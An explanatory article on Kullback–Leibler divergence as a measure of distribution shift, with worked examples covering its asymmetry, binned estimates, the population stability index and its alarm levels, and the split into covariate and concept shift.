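# Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Measure of Shift Between Training Data and Out-of-Distribution Data

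## What does Kullback–Leibler divergence measure?

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy in information theory, measures how far one probability distribution departs from a reference distribution. *On information and sufficiency* (Kullback and Leibler, 1951) introduced it as a statistical tool. In machine learning, a developer trains a model on examples from a training distribution Q, but people may then use the model on inputs from a different distribution P, for example after a hospital buys a different scanner or researchers move a wildlife camera to another wood. The divergence of P from Q, written D(P‖Q), is a natural candidate for measuring that gap with a single number.

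### In-distribution and out-of-distribution data

Classical learning theory assumes that training and test samples come from the same distribution. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) drops that assumption. Each example is a pair, an input x and a label y, and a distribution shift is any difference between the joint distributions of the training pairs and the test pairs. Ordinary training minimises average error on the training examples, and under a shift the resulting model may fail badly. The survey also points out that no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to the training data. A claim that a model copes with shift therefore means little unless it specifies the kind and amount of shift. D(P‖Q) is one attempt to measure the amount.

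Data from Q are in-distribution, and data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the terms in this broad way, but cautions that the label OOD does not by itself specify what changed. Other authors use the term more narrowly. In the thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), OOD inputs are those that differ significantly from the training data, such as scenarios or classes that the model was not trained on. Neighbouring fields such as anomaly detection and novelty detection use slightly different definitions again, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024).

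KL divergence fits the broad sense better because it is positive whenever P and Q differ, and its size measures how much they differ. The narrow sense needs a cut-off for "significantly", which the formula does not provide.

### The definition

Suppose first that x can take only separate values, such as the species in a photograph. Then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [ P(x) / Q(x) ],

where the sum runs over all values of x. For each value, divide its probability in the new data by its probability in the training data, take the logarithm, and average the results with P's probabilities as the weights. For a continuous x, such as a temperature, densities p and q take the place of the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum:

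D(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) ln [ p(x) / q(x) ] dx.

Verdú (2024), in *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference*, describes the divergence as the expected log-likelihood ratio when the data come from P. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits. A value of x that never occurs under P adds nothing to the sum, but a value that occurs under P and has zero probability under Q makes the divergence infinite.

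For example, suppose a wildlife camera photographs deer, foxes and badgers, and we record only the species in each picture. In the training set, 70% of the pictures show deer, 20% foxes and 10% badgers. At the new site, the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Species | Training share Q | New share P | P / Q | ln(P / Q) | P × ln(P / Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.714 | −0.3365 | −0.1682 |
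| Fox | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.4055 | 0.1216 |
| Badger | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.6931 | 0.1386 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | | 0.0920 |

D(P‖Q) is about 0.092 nats, or 0.133 bits. The deer term is negative because deer are rarer at the new site than in the training set, so a picture of a deer looks more like training data. Foxes and badgers each gained ten percentage points, but badgers add more to the total because their share doubled, while the foxes' share grew by only half. Because the formula uses ratios, a rare category can change the total a good deal.

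It is hard to judge at first sight whether 0.092 nats is a lot, partly because small divergences behave like squared distances. If only half of the incoming pictures come from the new site and the rest from the old one, the shares are 60%, 25% and 15%. Each share has changed by half as much as before, but the divergence drops to 0.024 nats, about a quarter of its original value. If one picture in ten comes from the new site, the divergence is 0.001 nats, about a ninetieth of the original. One divergence may therefore be far smaller than another even when the shifts themselves differ much less in size.

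### Extra code length, and evidence per sample

The number has two standard readings, and both are exact.

One interpretation comes from data compression. A code gives each species a string of binary digits, and an efficient code gives short strings to common species. The ideal length for an outcome of probability q is −log₂ q bits, an average that practical codes can approach by encoding many items together. For the training shares, the ideal lengths are 0.51 bits for a deer, 2.32 for a fox and 3.32 for a badger. At the new site, that code would use 1.618 bits per picture on average, because the long strings come up more often. A code built for the new shares would use 1.485 bits. The difference, 0.133 bits, is D(P‖Q) in base 2, because subtracting the ideal lengths under P from those under Q and averaging over P gives the definition of the divergence. The reference page *Kullback Leibler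 Distance (KL)* describes it as the expected extra message length per datum from using a code for the wrong distribution.

KL divergence can also be read as the average evidence each picture gives about where a batch came from. If we don't know which site produced the batch, each picture multiplies the odds in favour of the new site by P(x)/Q(x). A badger doubles the odds, a fox raises them by half, and a deer cuts them to 71% of what they were. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If the batch does come from the new site, each picture adds 0.092 nats of evidence on average. After 50 pictures the expected total is 4.6 nats, which corresponds to odds of 100 to 1.

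That is an average, and a single batch can differ from it widely. One picture's contribution has a standard deviation of about 0.44 nats, almost five times its mean, so the total over 50 pictures has a standard deviation of about 3.1 nats. Some batches of 50 from the new site will still look more likely to have come from the old one.

Over many samples, averages outweigh chance variation, which is why the divergence matters in hypothesis testing, the branch of statistics that decides between competing explanations of where data came from. Among tests with a fixed, small chance of failing to recognise pictures from the new site, the best one has a probability of mistaking n pictures from the old site for new ones that falls roughly as e^(−nD(P‖Q)) when n is large. Verdú credits the statistician Herman Chernoff with discovering such a role for the divergence. Blahut (1974), in *Hypothesis Testing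 and Information Theory*, later developed the theory in parallel with that of communication over noisy channels, and called the quantity "discrimination".

Kullback and Leibler were also interested in evidence. They generalised the definition of information that Claude Shannon had given a few years earlier for problems of communication. According to Verdú, they saw that the new quantity could play a pivotal part in statistical inference, but not in Shannon's problems of compression and transmission. The entry *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics also ties its introduction to discrimination, the problem of telling statistical populations apart. The terminology is still inconsistent. Verdú uses "relative entropy" for D(P‖Q), whereas the encyclopedia's entry *Kullback–Leibler information* uses the same term for the negative of that quantity.

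### Properties

The divergence is never negative, even though individual terms, such as the one for deer, can be. This follows from the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, which holds for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Substituting t = Q(x)/P(x) and averaging over P turns the left side into −D(P‖Q). The right side is then at most zero, because the ratios Q(x)/P(x) average to at most one. The divergence is exactly zero only when the ratio equals one everywhere that P puts any probability, which means that the two distributions are the same.

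D(P‖Q) is not a metric, the mathematical term for a proper distance. A metric must be symmetric, but swapping P and Q in the camera example changes the divergence from 0.092 to 0.085 nats, and in other cases the change is far larger. A metric must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two points is never greater than the total distance through a third. KL divergence violates this for three normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0, 1 and 2. The divergence is 0.5 nats for each neighbouring pair, which adds up to 1 nat, but it is 2 nats for the outer pair.

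The KL divergence from one distribution to another can exceed the sum of the divergences for two steps through a third, but for Gaussian distributions (bell curves in any number of dimensions) the excess is limited when the steps are small. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* that if the two steps have small divergences a and b, the direct divergence is at most about 3a + 3b + 2√(ab). Two steps of 0.01 nats can thus produce a direct divergence of roughly 0.08 nats, but not much more. The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions.

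Invertible transformations leave the divergence unchanged. For example, converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit rescales both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio p/q. Verdú proves this invariance for any relabelling that keeps different values different. It is convenient because the result does not depend on the units of measurement, but it also means that the formula does not account for how similar inputs are. If the third category in the camera example were lorries instead of badgers, with the same shares, D(P‖Q) would still be 0.092 nats, although most people would consider lorries in a wood a bigger change.

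Processing that discards information can lower the divergence but never raise it, a result called the data-processing inequality. Applying the same processing to data from P and from Q creates no new difference between them, so any difference in the output was already in the input. For example, if foxes and badgers are merged into "carnivores", the new data is 50% deer and 50% carnivores, compared with 70% and 30% in training, and the divergence is 0.087 nats. Very little of the divergence is lost, because both merged species had become more common. If deer are merged with badgers instead, the rise in badgers partly offsets the fall in deer, and only 0.028 nats remain.

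Kullback and Leibler ended their paper with the question of which summary to keep when one cannot keep all the data, and the blog post *Kullback and Leibler* (2014) works through their example. One hypothesis, P, gives four categories probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, while the other, Q, gives each category 0.25. The divergence of P from Q is 0.218 nats for the full data. Suppose the observer can learn only which of two groups an observation fell into. Grouping the first two categories against the last two preserves 0.193 nats. Grouping the second category against the other three preserves only 0.006, which makes the two hypotheses almost impossible to tell apart.

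The data processing inequality matters in practice because engineers seldom compare raw inputs. They compare summaries, such as histograms or the features that a neural network extracts from images. The true divergence between two sets of summaries is a lower bound on the divergence between the inputs they were computed from. A large value therefore proves that the inputs shifted a lot, but a small value may only mean that the summaries left out what changed.

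If the parts of an input are independent of one another under both P and Q, the total divergence is the sum of the parts' divergences, because each joint probability is a product and the logarithm turns products into sums. Small shifts can therefore accumulate. If the mean of each of 1,000 independent, normally distributed coordinates shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, each coordinate contributes only 0.005 nats, a shift too small to notice in a plot of that coordinate. The total is 5 nats, so the average log-likelihood ratio for one complete input corresponds to odds of nearly 150 to 1.

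### Two Gaussian distributions

For most pairs of continuous distributions the integral has no simple solution. Gaussians are the great exception, which explains why they turn up so often in work on the divergence. Let the new data P have mean m and covariance matrix S, and the training data Q have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, both in n dimensions. (A covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.) The formula, which Zhang and colleagues take as their starting point, is

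D(P‖Q) = ½ [ (m − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹S) − n + ln(det Σ / det S) ].

Here tr is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) and det is the determinant, which for a covariance matrix measures the volume of the spread.

The first term in the brackets is the squared distance between the means, measured in standard deviations of the training data. In one dimension, a shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 nats to the divergence, and a shift of two adds 2 nats. In higher dimensions, the contribution also depends on the direction of the shift. Suppose the training data have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another, with no correlation between them. Moving the mean by 0.5 adds 0.125 nats along the first axis but 12.5 nats along the second, because training data rarely lie that far from the mean along the second axis.

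The remaining terms compare the covariances and sum to zero when S equals Σ. In one dimension they reduce to ½(r − 1 − ln r), where r is the variance of the new data divided by that of the training data. If the new data have twice the standard deviation of the training data, r is 4 and the terms add 0.81 nats to the divergence. If the new data have half the standard deviation, r is ¼ and the terms add 0.32 nats. The increase is larger for wider data because more of the new inputs fall where training data were scarce.

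In n dimensions, the same expression applies along n separate directions, each with its own variance ratio, and the formula adds up the results. Zhang and colleagues use this in their proofs. They first apply an invertible linear map that turns one of the two Gaussians into the standard one, which doesn't change the divergence because of the invariance property. The remaining expression depends on the function x − ln x, which has its minimum value of 1 at x = 1. Every mismatch in variance therefore adds to the divergence, so a direction that is too wide cannot compensate for one that is too narrow.

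Kullback–Leibler divergence also reflects changes in correlation. Suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated in the training data but have a correlation of 0.8 in the new data, with the same means and variances. Checking each coordinate separately would find no change, but the formula gives a divergence of 0.51 nats.

Real data are seldom Gaussian, but people often fit a Gaussian to each data set and apply the formula to the two fits. The result then reflects only the means and covariances. For example, a uniform distribution with mean zero and variance one has a divergence of about 0.18 nats from the standard normal distribution, but the formula returns zero because the two distributions have the same mean and variance.

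## Does it matter which way round the divergence is taken?

The order can change the result substantially. Suppose two Gaussians have mean zero and standard deviations of 3 and 1. If the new data P follow the wider one and the training data Q follow the narrower one, D(P‖Q) is 2.90 nats. If the distributions are swapped, it is 0.65 nats.

The two directions differ because of the tails. At an input x, the logarithm of the wide density divided by the narrow one is (4/9)x² − 1.10, which grows without limit as x moves away from zero. An input at x = 6 is only two standard deviations out for the wide distribution, but it contributes nearly 15 nats because the narrow distribution almost never produces it. When the ratio is inverted, no input can contribute more than 1.10 nats, a maximum reached at x = 0, where the narrow density is three times the wide one.

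### Inputs that training could not have produced

The gap between the two orders can even be infinite. Suppose that 99% of a wildlife camera's new pictures come from the training distribution Q, and the other 1% show wolves, which had zero probability in training. The wolves lie outside the support of Q, the set of inputs to which Q gives positive probability, so D(P‖Q) is infinite, where P is the distribution of new pictures. D(Q‖P) averages over training pictures, none of which shows a wolf. Each kind of training picture is 1% rarer under P, so D(Q‖P) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.010 nats.

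The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinities by comparing each distribution with their equal mixture, M = ½(P + Q), and taking the average, ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M). Both terms are finite because M gives positive probability to anything that P or Q can produce. Swapping P and Q doesn't change the result, which is at most ln 2 (about 0.693 nats) and reaches that value when the two distributions have no inputs in common. For the wolves, it is 0.0035 nats.

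Both KL values describe something about detecting the shift. A monitor that raises the alarm only when it finds a wolf never gives a false alarm, because the old distribution cannot produce one. The infinite D(P‖Q) reflects the fact that a single wolf proves the distribution has changed. But the monitor may need many pictures to find one. The chance that n new pictures include no wolves is 0.99ⁿ, which equals e^(−nD(Q‖P)), and it takes about 300 pictures to bring that chance below 5%. More generally, for a fixed false-alarm rate, D(Q‖P) determines how quickly the best test's chance of missing a shift falls as the number of pictures grows.

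For a safety alarm, D(P‖Q), with the new data first, is the better order. The main worry is that the model now receives inputs it had little or no chance to learn from, and D(P‖Q) gives those inputs a large weight. D(Q‖P) is most sensitive to training inputs that no longer appear. If badgers vanished from the original camera example while deer and foxes kept the same proportions relative to each other, D(Q‖P) would be infinite and D(P‖Q) only 0.105 nats, although a classifier that had learned all three species would see nothing new. Disappearances can still be worth a separate alarm, since a thermometer that no longer reports high temperatures may be broken.

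However, this divergence is infinite whether wolves make up 1% of the new pictures or 40%, so a monitor should also report the share of new inputs that falls outside the training support.

### A limit on the asymmetry for Gaussians

Two Gaussians with invertible covariance matrices never give an infinite divergence, because each has positive density everywhere. Zhang and colleagues proved something stronger: a small divergence in one direction puts a ceiling on the other. If one direction is at most ε, the other is at most

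½ [ 1/w − ln(1/w) − 1 ],

where w is the smaller solution of w − ln w = 1 + 2ε. Some values show how the ceiling grows.

| One direction, at most (nats) | Other direction, at most (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0115 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 71 |

For small ε, a simpler and slightly looser bound is roughly ε + 2ε^1.5. The exact bound is the best possible, and the pair with standard deviations of 3 and 1 attains it. For that pair, w is 1/9, and a divergence of 0.65 nats in one direction gives a bound of 2.90 nats, which equals the divergence in the other direction. A matching theorem gives a lower bound, so if one direction is at least 2.90 nats, the other must be at least 0.65.

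Neither result depends on the number of dimensions, because the imbalance is greatest when the means are equal and the variances differ along only one direction.

If Gaussians fitted to two data sets have a divergence of 0.01 nats in one direction, the divergence in the other direction is also small, so the order matters little. The relaxed triangle inequality described earlier also makes it possible to bound the divergence over several months from small month-to-month divergences. Both results assume that the distributions are Gaussian. In the wolf example, the divergence is 0.010 nats in one direction and infinite in the other, so a small divergence in one direction does not limit the other for distributions in general.

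### Binned data

Companies that monitor deployed models rarely fit densities. Lopatecki (2023), chief executive of the monitoring company Arize, describes the usual method in an introduction titled *KL Divergence*. For each feature, such as the size of a card payment, an engineer divides the range into bins, calculates the share of training data and of new data in each bin, and applies the formula for discrete distributions. The number of bins is partly a matter of taste. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give 10 to 20 as typical in credit risk and recommend bins that follow a bank's rating grades or hold equal numbers of training cases.

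Binning discards information, so by the data-processing inequality it can lower the divergence but never raise it. The loss can be largest for the shifts that are most important for a safety alarm to detect. Suppose there are ten bins with 10% of the training data each, and the top bin has no upper limit. If 1% of the new data lie above any possible training value and the rest follow the training distribution, the top bin's share rises from 10% to 10.9%. Binning then reduces the divergence from infinity to 0.0004 nats. A separate bin for values beyond the training range would expose the change, but that bin is empty in training, so the divergence would be infinite again.

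The order a given piece of software uses is also worth checking. Lopatecki's worked example puts the baseline first, which is D(Q‖P) in the notation used here. The example tracks the purpose of loans, where "medical" rises from 2% to 8% of cases and "vacation" falls from 23% to 17%. With the baseline first, the medical term is −0.028 and the vacation term is 0.070, so the category that quadrupled lowers the total. With the new data first, the terms are 0.111 and −0.051.

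Lopatecki observes that, with the baseline first, about the only way to get a large value is to push a bin down towards zero. For example, a fall from 9% to 0.5% adds 0.26 nats. A bin that grows from 0.5% to 9% contributes −0.014 nats in this order, but 0.26 nats with the new data first. His order is therefore wrong for a safety alarm, which needs to detect that growth.

### The population stability index

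Banks mostly avoid the choice by adding the two directions together. Their standard measure, the population stability index (PSI), is

PSI = Σ (P − Q) ln(P/Q) = D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P),

where P and Q are now the shares in each bin. No term can be negative, because P − Q and the logarithm always have the same sign. For the deer, foxes and badgers, PSI is 0.092 + 0.085, or 0.177. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, identify PSI as an estimate of a symmetric divergence that Jeffreys introduced in the 1940s.

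The symmetry of PSI is convenient because, as Lopatecki explains, engineers tracking down a fault often swap one baseline for another, and results that depend on the order are hard to compare. This is one reason Arize's software uses PSI by default. But adding the two directions makes empty bins a problem in either sample. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that PSI becomes infinite whenever a category appears in one sample but not the other.

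A common remedy is to put a floor under every bin, a small share that no bin may fall below. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, did this when they compared the small filters that image-recognition networks learn. They sorted the values into 70 equal-width bins, set a minimum share for each, and added the two directions. The floor prevents division by zero, but the result then depends on the floor. In the wolf example, with one bin for wolves and one for everything else, and with the other bin's share adjusted so that the total stays at one, the values are:

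| Training share assigned to wolves | D(P‖Q) | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.082 | 0.092 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.174 | 0.184 |

Although the data are the same in every row, each tenfold cut in the floor adds about 0.023 nats, and the lowest floor raises PSI above 0.10, a level at which many banks start to investigate. The table helps explain why Lopatecki considers the treatment of empty bins the most important part of binning in practice.

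A defensible floor depends on the size of the training sample. If 10,000 training pictures include no wolf, the true share of wolves could still be about 3 in 10,000, since at that share 5% of samples this size would contain no wolves. A sample of 10,000 pictures is far too small to justify a floor of 1 in 10 billion.

Merging a sparse bin with its neighbour avoids the need for a floor but loses some detail. The Jensen–Shannon divergence needs no floor when a bin is empty in only one of the two samples. Potgieter and colleagues' version of PSI skips any bin that is empty in the new sample, which keeps the result finite but omits the term for a category that has vanished.

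### What feature-by-feature checks miss

Lopatecki notes that monitoring teams typically apply the divergence to each feature separately. This misses changes in correlation, in binned data as well as in the Gaussians of the previous section. Suppose a lender records whether each applicant has a high income and whether they have high debts. In training, half the applicants have a high income and half have high debts, independently, so each of the four combinations makes up 25%. In the new data, 45% have both, 45% have neither, and each of the two mixed combinations makes up 5%.

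Each feature still splits half and half, so its PSI is zero. On the four combinations, D(P‖Q) is 0.37 nats and PSI is 0.88, a very large change by banking standards. Checking every pair of features would detect this change, but 20 features make 190 pairs, and ten bins per feature give each pair 100 cells to fill. Even then, a pattern involving three features can change while the distribution of every pair stays the same.

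Watching only the model's output is no safer. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe shifts in two customer attributes, one raising the predicted risk of default and the other lowering it. The average prediction barely moves, so an analyst who checks only that average will wrongly conclude that the population is stable.

### Where the alarm levels come from

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means the population has not changed enough to require action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 means the model may need rebuilding. Potgieter and colleagues traced the earliest reference to the index, its name and these levels to a 1994 text by Lewis. Lewis presented the levels in an example, without formulating a statistical hypothesis, and they do not depend on sample size. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, also found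 that people use them without considering how often they lead to false alarms or missed shifts. Some sources use different levels. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, for example, sets the threshold for "severely different" at 0.2.

If a normally distributed feature keeps its variance and its mean moves by d standard deviations, PSI before binning is d². The PSI levels of 0.10 and 0.25 therefore correspond to shifts of about a third and exactly half of a standard deviation. KL divergence in either direction is half the PSI in this case, so the same shifts give 0.05 and 0.125. The "industry standard" of 0.2 that Lopatecki mentions for KL thus corresponds to a PSI of about 0.4, which makes it a much more lenient threshold than it appears.

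Sampling noise is the bigger difficulty. Suppose that n training cases and m new cases come from the same distribution, with true share p in a given bin. The two observed shares will differ a little by chance. When they are close, ln(P/Q) is approximately (P − Q)/p, so the bin's term in PSI is approximately (P − Q)²/p. The variance of P − Q is p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m), which makes the average term (1 − p)(1/n + 1/m). The shares p add up to one over the B bins, so the average PSI with no shift at all is

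(B − 1)(1/n + 1/m).

With ten bins and 200 cases on each side, that is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

When nothing has changed, the same approximation gives PSI the distribution of (1/n + 1/m) times a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, the distribution used in the standard test for comparing counts. With ten bins and 200 cases in each sample, PSI then exceeds 0.10 about 35% of the time. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need a threshold of 0.17, or 0.034 with 1,000 cases in each sample.

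Karasan and Hekimoğlu derived the corresponding distributions for the other measures. With no shift, KL in a single direction behaves like half of PSI, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence like an eighth of PSI. Across 10,000 simulated pairs of samples, their average PSI was 0.0183, against a prediction of 0.0180. That prediction is correct for 1,000 cases in each sample, but the paper states 500, for which the formula gives 0.036. They advise using the approximation only with at least 400 cases in each sample and at least five expected in every bin.

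With small samples, PSI can often reach the conventional levels even when there is no shift. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million new samples of 50 cases in ten bins, with no shift. They treated the training shares as exactly known, which removes the 1/n term for training cases. PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of the samples, more than the roughly 19% that the chi-square approximation predicts. With 100 cases per sample, the figure fell to 0.9%. For a fixed set of bins, the formula implies that PSI tends to decrease as sample size grows, because noise contributes less, although Minitab warns that it tends to increase.

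They also criticise how the 0.25 level behaves in large samples. When the true divergence was 0.10, only 0.03% of samples of 500 reached it. This criticism is weaker, because Lewis's scheme uses 0.25 to mark larger shifts, and a PSI that settles near 0.10 is an accurate estimate. However, nobody has shown that a shift of 0.10 is harmless to a particular model.

Replacing the fixed levels with a significance test solves the noise problem, but with enough data such a test flags shifts that hardly anyone would care about. Karasan and Hekimoğlu simulated a mean shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, for which PSI before binning is 0.0625, well inside Lewis's "no action" band. A chi-square test on PSI detected the shift in 32% of trials with 200 cases in each sample and in 96% with 1,000. A test on the Jensen–Shannon divergence detected it in only 27% of trials at the smaller size, but also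 gave fewer false alarms (4.3% against 5.6%). Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank whose share of male customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, with 100,000 customers in each sample. PSI is only 0.0001, yet a standard test rejects "no change" with a p-value of 0.15%.

Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose testing whether the shift exceeds a tolerance that the bank sets in advance, such as five percentage points in any category. Their statistic sums (P − Q)²/Q over the bins, and its alarm threshold depends on the tolerance, the sample size and the number of bins. The bank cannot learn from the bin counts how large a shift its model can tolerate.

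## Which kinds of shift does the divergence register?

A bank's bin counts describe its applicants, but the bank's model also depends on how often each kind of applicant defaults. P and Q must be joint distributions of inputs x and labels y to cover both. The divergence between two joint distributions is the sum of a part for the inputs and a part for the labels.

### The chain rule

The probability of a pair is the probability of the input times the probability of the label given that input, so P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x), and likewise for Q. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

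ln [ P(x, y) / Q(x, y) ] = ln [ P(x) / Q(x) ] + ln [ P(y|x) / Q(y|x) ].

Averaging both sides over pairs from the new data gives the chain rule:

D(P(x, y)‖Q(x, y)) = D(P(x)‖Q(x)) + E_P [ D(P(y|x)‖Q(y|x)) ],

where E_P is the average over inputs x drawn from P. The term for the inputs measures covariate shift, a change in the distribution of x. The term for the labels measures concept shift, a change in the distribution of y given x.

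Suppose a lender records only whether an applicant's income is high or low, and later whether the applicant defaults.

| Income | Training share | New share | Training default rate | New default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Low | 50% | 70% | 20% | 30% |

The covariate term is 0.082 nats. For low incomes, the divergence between the default rates is 0.028 nats, and 70% of new applicants have low incomes, so the concept term is 0.020 nats. The joint divergence is the sum of the two terms, 0.102 nats.

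The concept term depends on the new inputs as well as the labels. If the mix of applicants had stayed half and half, the same rise in defaults would have contributed only 0.014 nats. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, concede that this dependence slightly weakens the additivity of KL, but they doubt that any measure can avoid it, and they still chose KL mainly because it is additive. Their method extends the chain rule to many variables linked by a causal graph, such as a retailer's demand forecast, labour cost and stock level. Each variable contributes the average divergence between its old and new distributions given its direct causes, and a variable whose mechanism has not changed contributes zero.

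Without labels for the new data, the lender can calculate only the covariate term. Because the concept term is never negative, the covariate term is a lower bound on the joint divergence, but it gives no upper bound. Loans take months or years to default, so the lender may have only the covariate term for a long time.

Some work on images uses the two terms differently. In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) start from the definitions above but then use "covariate shift" for a change of style, such as added noise, and "concept shift" for a change of meaning, such as pictures of classes absent from training. They point out that the label for a given image rarely changes. Pictures of a new class are new inputs, so they raise the covariate term in the chain rule, and unlabelled data can reveal them.

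### When size and importance part

Suppose a hospital's new scanner prints a small watermark in an empty corner of every image, and no training image had one. All the new images lie outside the training support, so the input divergence is infinite, but the watermark won't affect the predictions of a classifier that doesn't use that corner. If one training image in 10,000 had carried the watermark, and nothing else had changed, the divergence would be ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, which is still large for a change that is harmless to this classifier.

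Suppose a factory's software update swaps the codes for "sound" and "faulty". The distribution of part photographs doesn't change, so the input divergence is zero, but the accuracy of a classifier that was right 95% of the time falls to 5%. Only the concept term registers the change. If each kind of part had the same label 95% of the time in training, that term is 2.65 nats.

In *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, Oda (2026) ran a milder version of this test on Covertype, a data set of forest plots labelled by the trees that grow there. He swapped the labels of two easily confused classes in a region that held 22% of the data. Every measure computed from the inputs alone stayed at zero, because the swap left the inputs unchanged. A measure that also used the labels detected the swap at nine standard deviations.

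Features that the model doesn't use can also dominate the divergence. If 1,000 independent Gaussian features that the model ignores each shift by a tenth of a standard deviation, they add 5 nats in total, while a full standard deviation shift in the one feature it uses adds only 0.5 nats. This happens because the divergence measures how easily an observer could tell the two data sets apart using any difference between them.

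### Shift as information about the source

Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, treat this problem of telling the data sets apart as the definition of shift. They put all the examples into one pool and attach a marker t to each, with t = 1 for training and t = 0 for test. The shift is the mutual information I(x, y; t), which is the average amount that an example reveals about its marker. Mutual information has a chain rule of its own:

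I(x, y; t) = I(x; t) + I(y; t|x).

The covariate part, I(x; t), measures how much information the input gives about the marker. The concept part, I(y; t|x), measures how much more the label gives once the input is known.

This is a different quantity from D(P‖Q). If a fraction w of the pool is training data, the pool has the distribution M = wQ + (1 − w)P, and

I(x, y; t) = w D(Q‖M) + (1 − w) D(P‖M).

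With equal shares, this quantity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It stays finite for other shares too, because each distribution is compared with the mixture. It cannot exceed the entropy of the marker, which is ln 2 nats for equal shares and 0.056 nats if 99% of the pool is training data. For the lender, equal shares give a covariate part of 0.021 nats and a concept part of 0.004 nats. Their total, 0.025 nats, is about a quarter of the KL total.

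Proposition 1 in the paper links the concept part to errors. Federici and his co-authors measure a model's error on either side as the average KL divergence of the true label probabilities from the model's predicted ones. A model that predicts the right probabilities therefore has zero error, even if the labels are noisy. Let α be the smaller of the two shares in the pool. Then, for any model,

training error + test error ≥ I(y; t|x) / (1 − α).

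The proof starts from the average of the two errors, weighted by the shares of training and test data in the pool. This average equals I(y; t|x) plus the divergence of the pooled label probabilities from the model's predictions. A divergence is never negative, so the weighted average is at least I(y; t|x). Neither weight is larger than 1 − α, so (1 − α) times the sum of the errors is at least as large as the weighted average. Dividing by 1 − α shows that the sum of the errors is at least I(y; t|x)/(1 − α).

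The minimum exists because the model gives one answer for each input, while the two data sets require different ones. In the factory example, if the shares are equal and the photograph fully determines the label, the concept part is ln 2, so the two errors must add up to at least 2 ln 2, or 1.39 nats. A model that answers "50% faulty" for every part reaches that minimum, with an error of ln 2 on each side. A model that has learned the old rule perfectly has no training error but an infinite test error, because it gives the new labels zero probability.

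The minimum can be far below the real error. For the lender, the minimum is 0.008 nats. A model that had learned the training default rates exactly would predict Q(y|x), so its test error would equal the concept term of D(P‖Q), which is 0.020 nats. Proposition 1 also sets no maximum. Federici and colleagues note that when an input has zero probability in training, the training data do not define the right answer, and nothing is guaranteed about the model's predictions without further assumptions.

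Because the total is bounded, covariate shift can also hide concept shift. Oda uses the same split with equal shares, so the two parts cannot sum to more than ln 2. If every new image has a watermark, the image alone identifies its source, so the covariate part equals ln 2 and the concept part is zero, even if every label is reversed. Oda therefore treats a small concept part as inconclusive when the covariate part is large.

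Below that ceiling, the concept part is easier to interpret than the corresponding KL term. Oda proves that if the inputs have not changed and each input has only one possible label, the concept part is ln 2 times the share of inputs whose label changed. If 22% of the labels changed, it would be 0.15 nats. The KL term would be infinite whether the share was 22% or 0.1%, because the new labels had zero probability in training. In *NICO++*, a collection of images for testing models under shift, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) also measure concept shift by how often the old and new labelling rules disagree. They calculate this share separately over the training inputs and the test inputs, and use both the smaller and the larger figure.

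### The split depends on which inputs are recorded

The way data is collected can cause concept shift even when nothing in the world has changed. Federici and his co-authors give the example of a model that predicts cholesterol from blood pressure, trained only on patients who complained of chest pain. These patients have higher cholesterol than other people with the same blood pressure, so the model's predictions are too high for the general population.

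A missing input can have the same effect. Suppose that low-income applicants default 10% of the time if their debts are small and 40% of the time if their debts are large. A third of the low-income applicants in the training data had large debts, which gives the 20% default rate in the table. Two thirds of the new low-income applicants have large debts, which gives 30%. A lender who doesn't record debts will find concept shift. If the lender records them, and debts among high-income applicants have not changed, the concept term drops to zero and the covariate term rises from 0.082 to 0.244 nats, which makes the shift visible in unlabelled data.

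However, Federici and his co-authors also describe a case in which dropping an input reduces concept shift, because the link between that input and the label came from how the data were selected.

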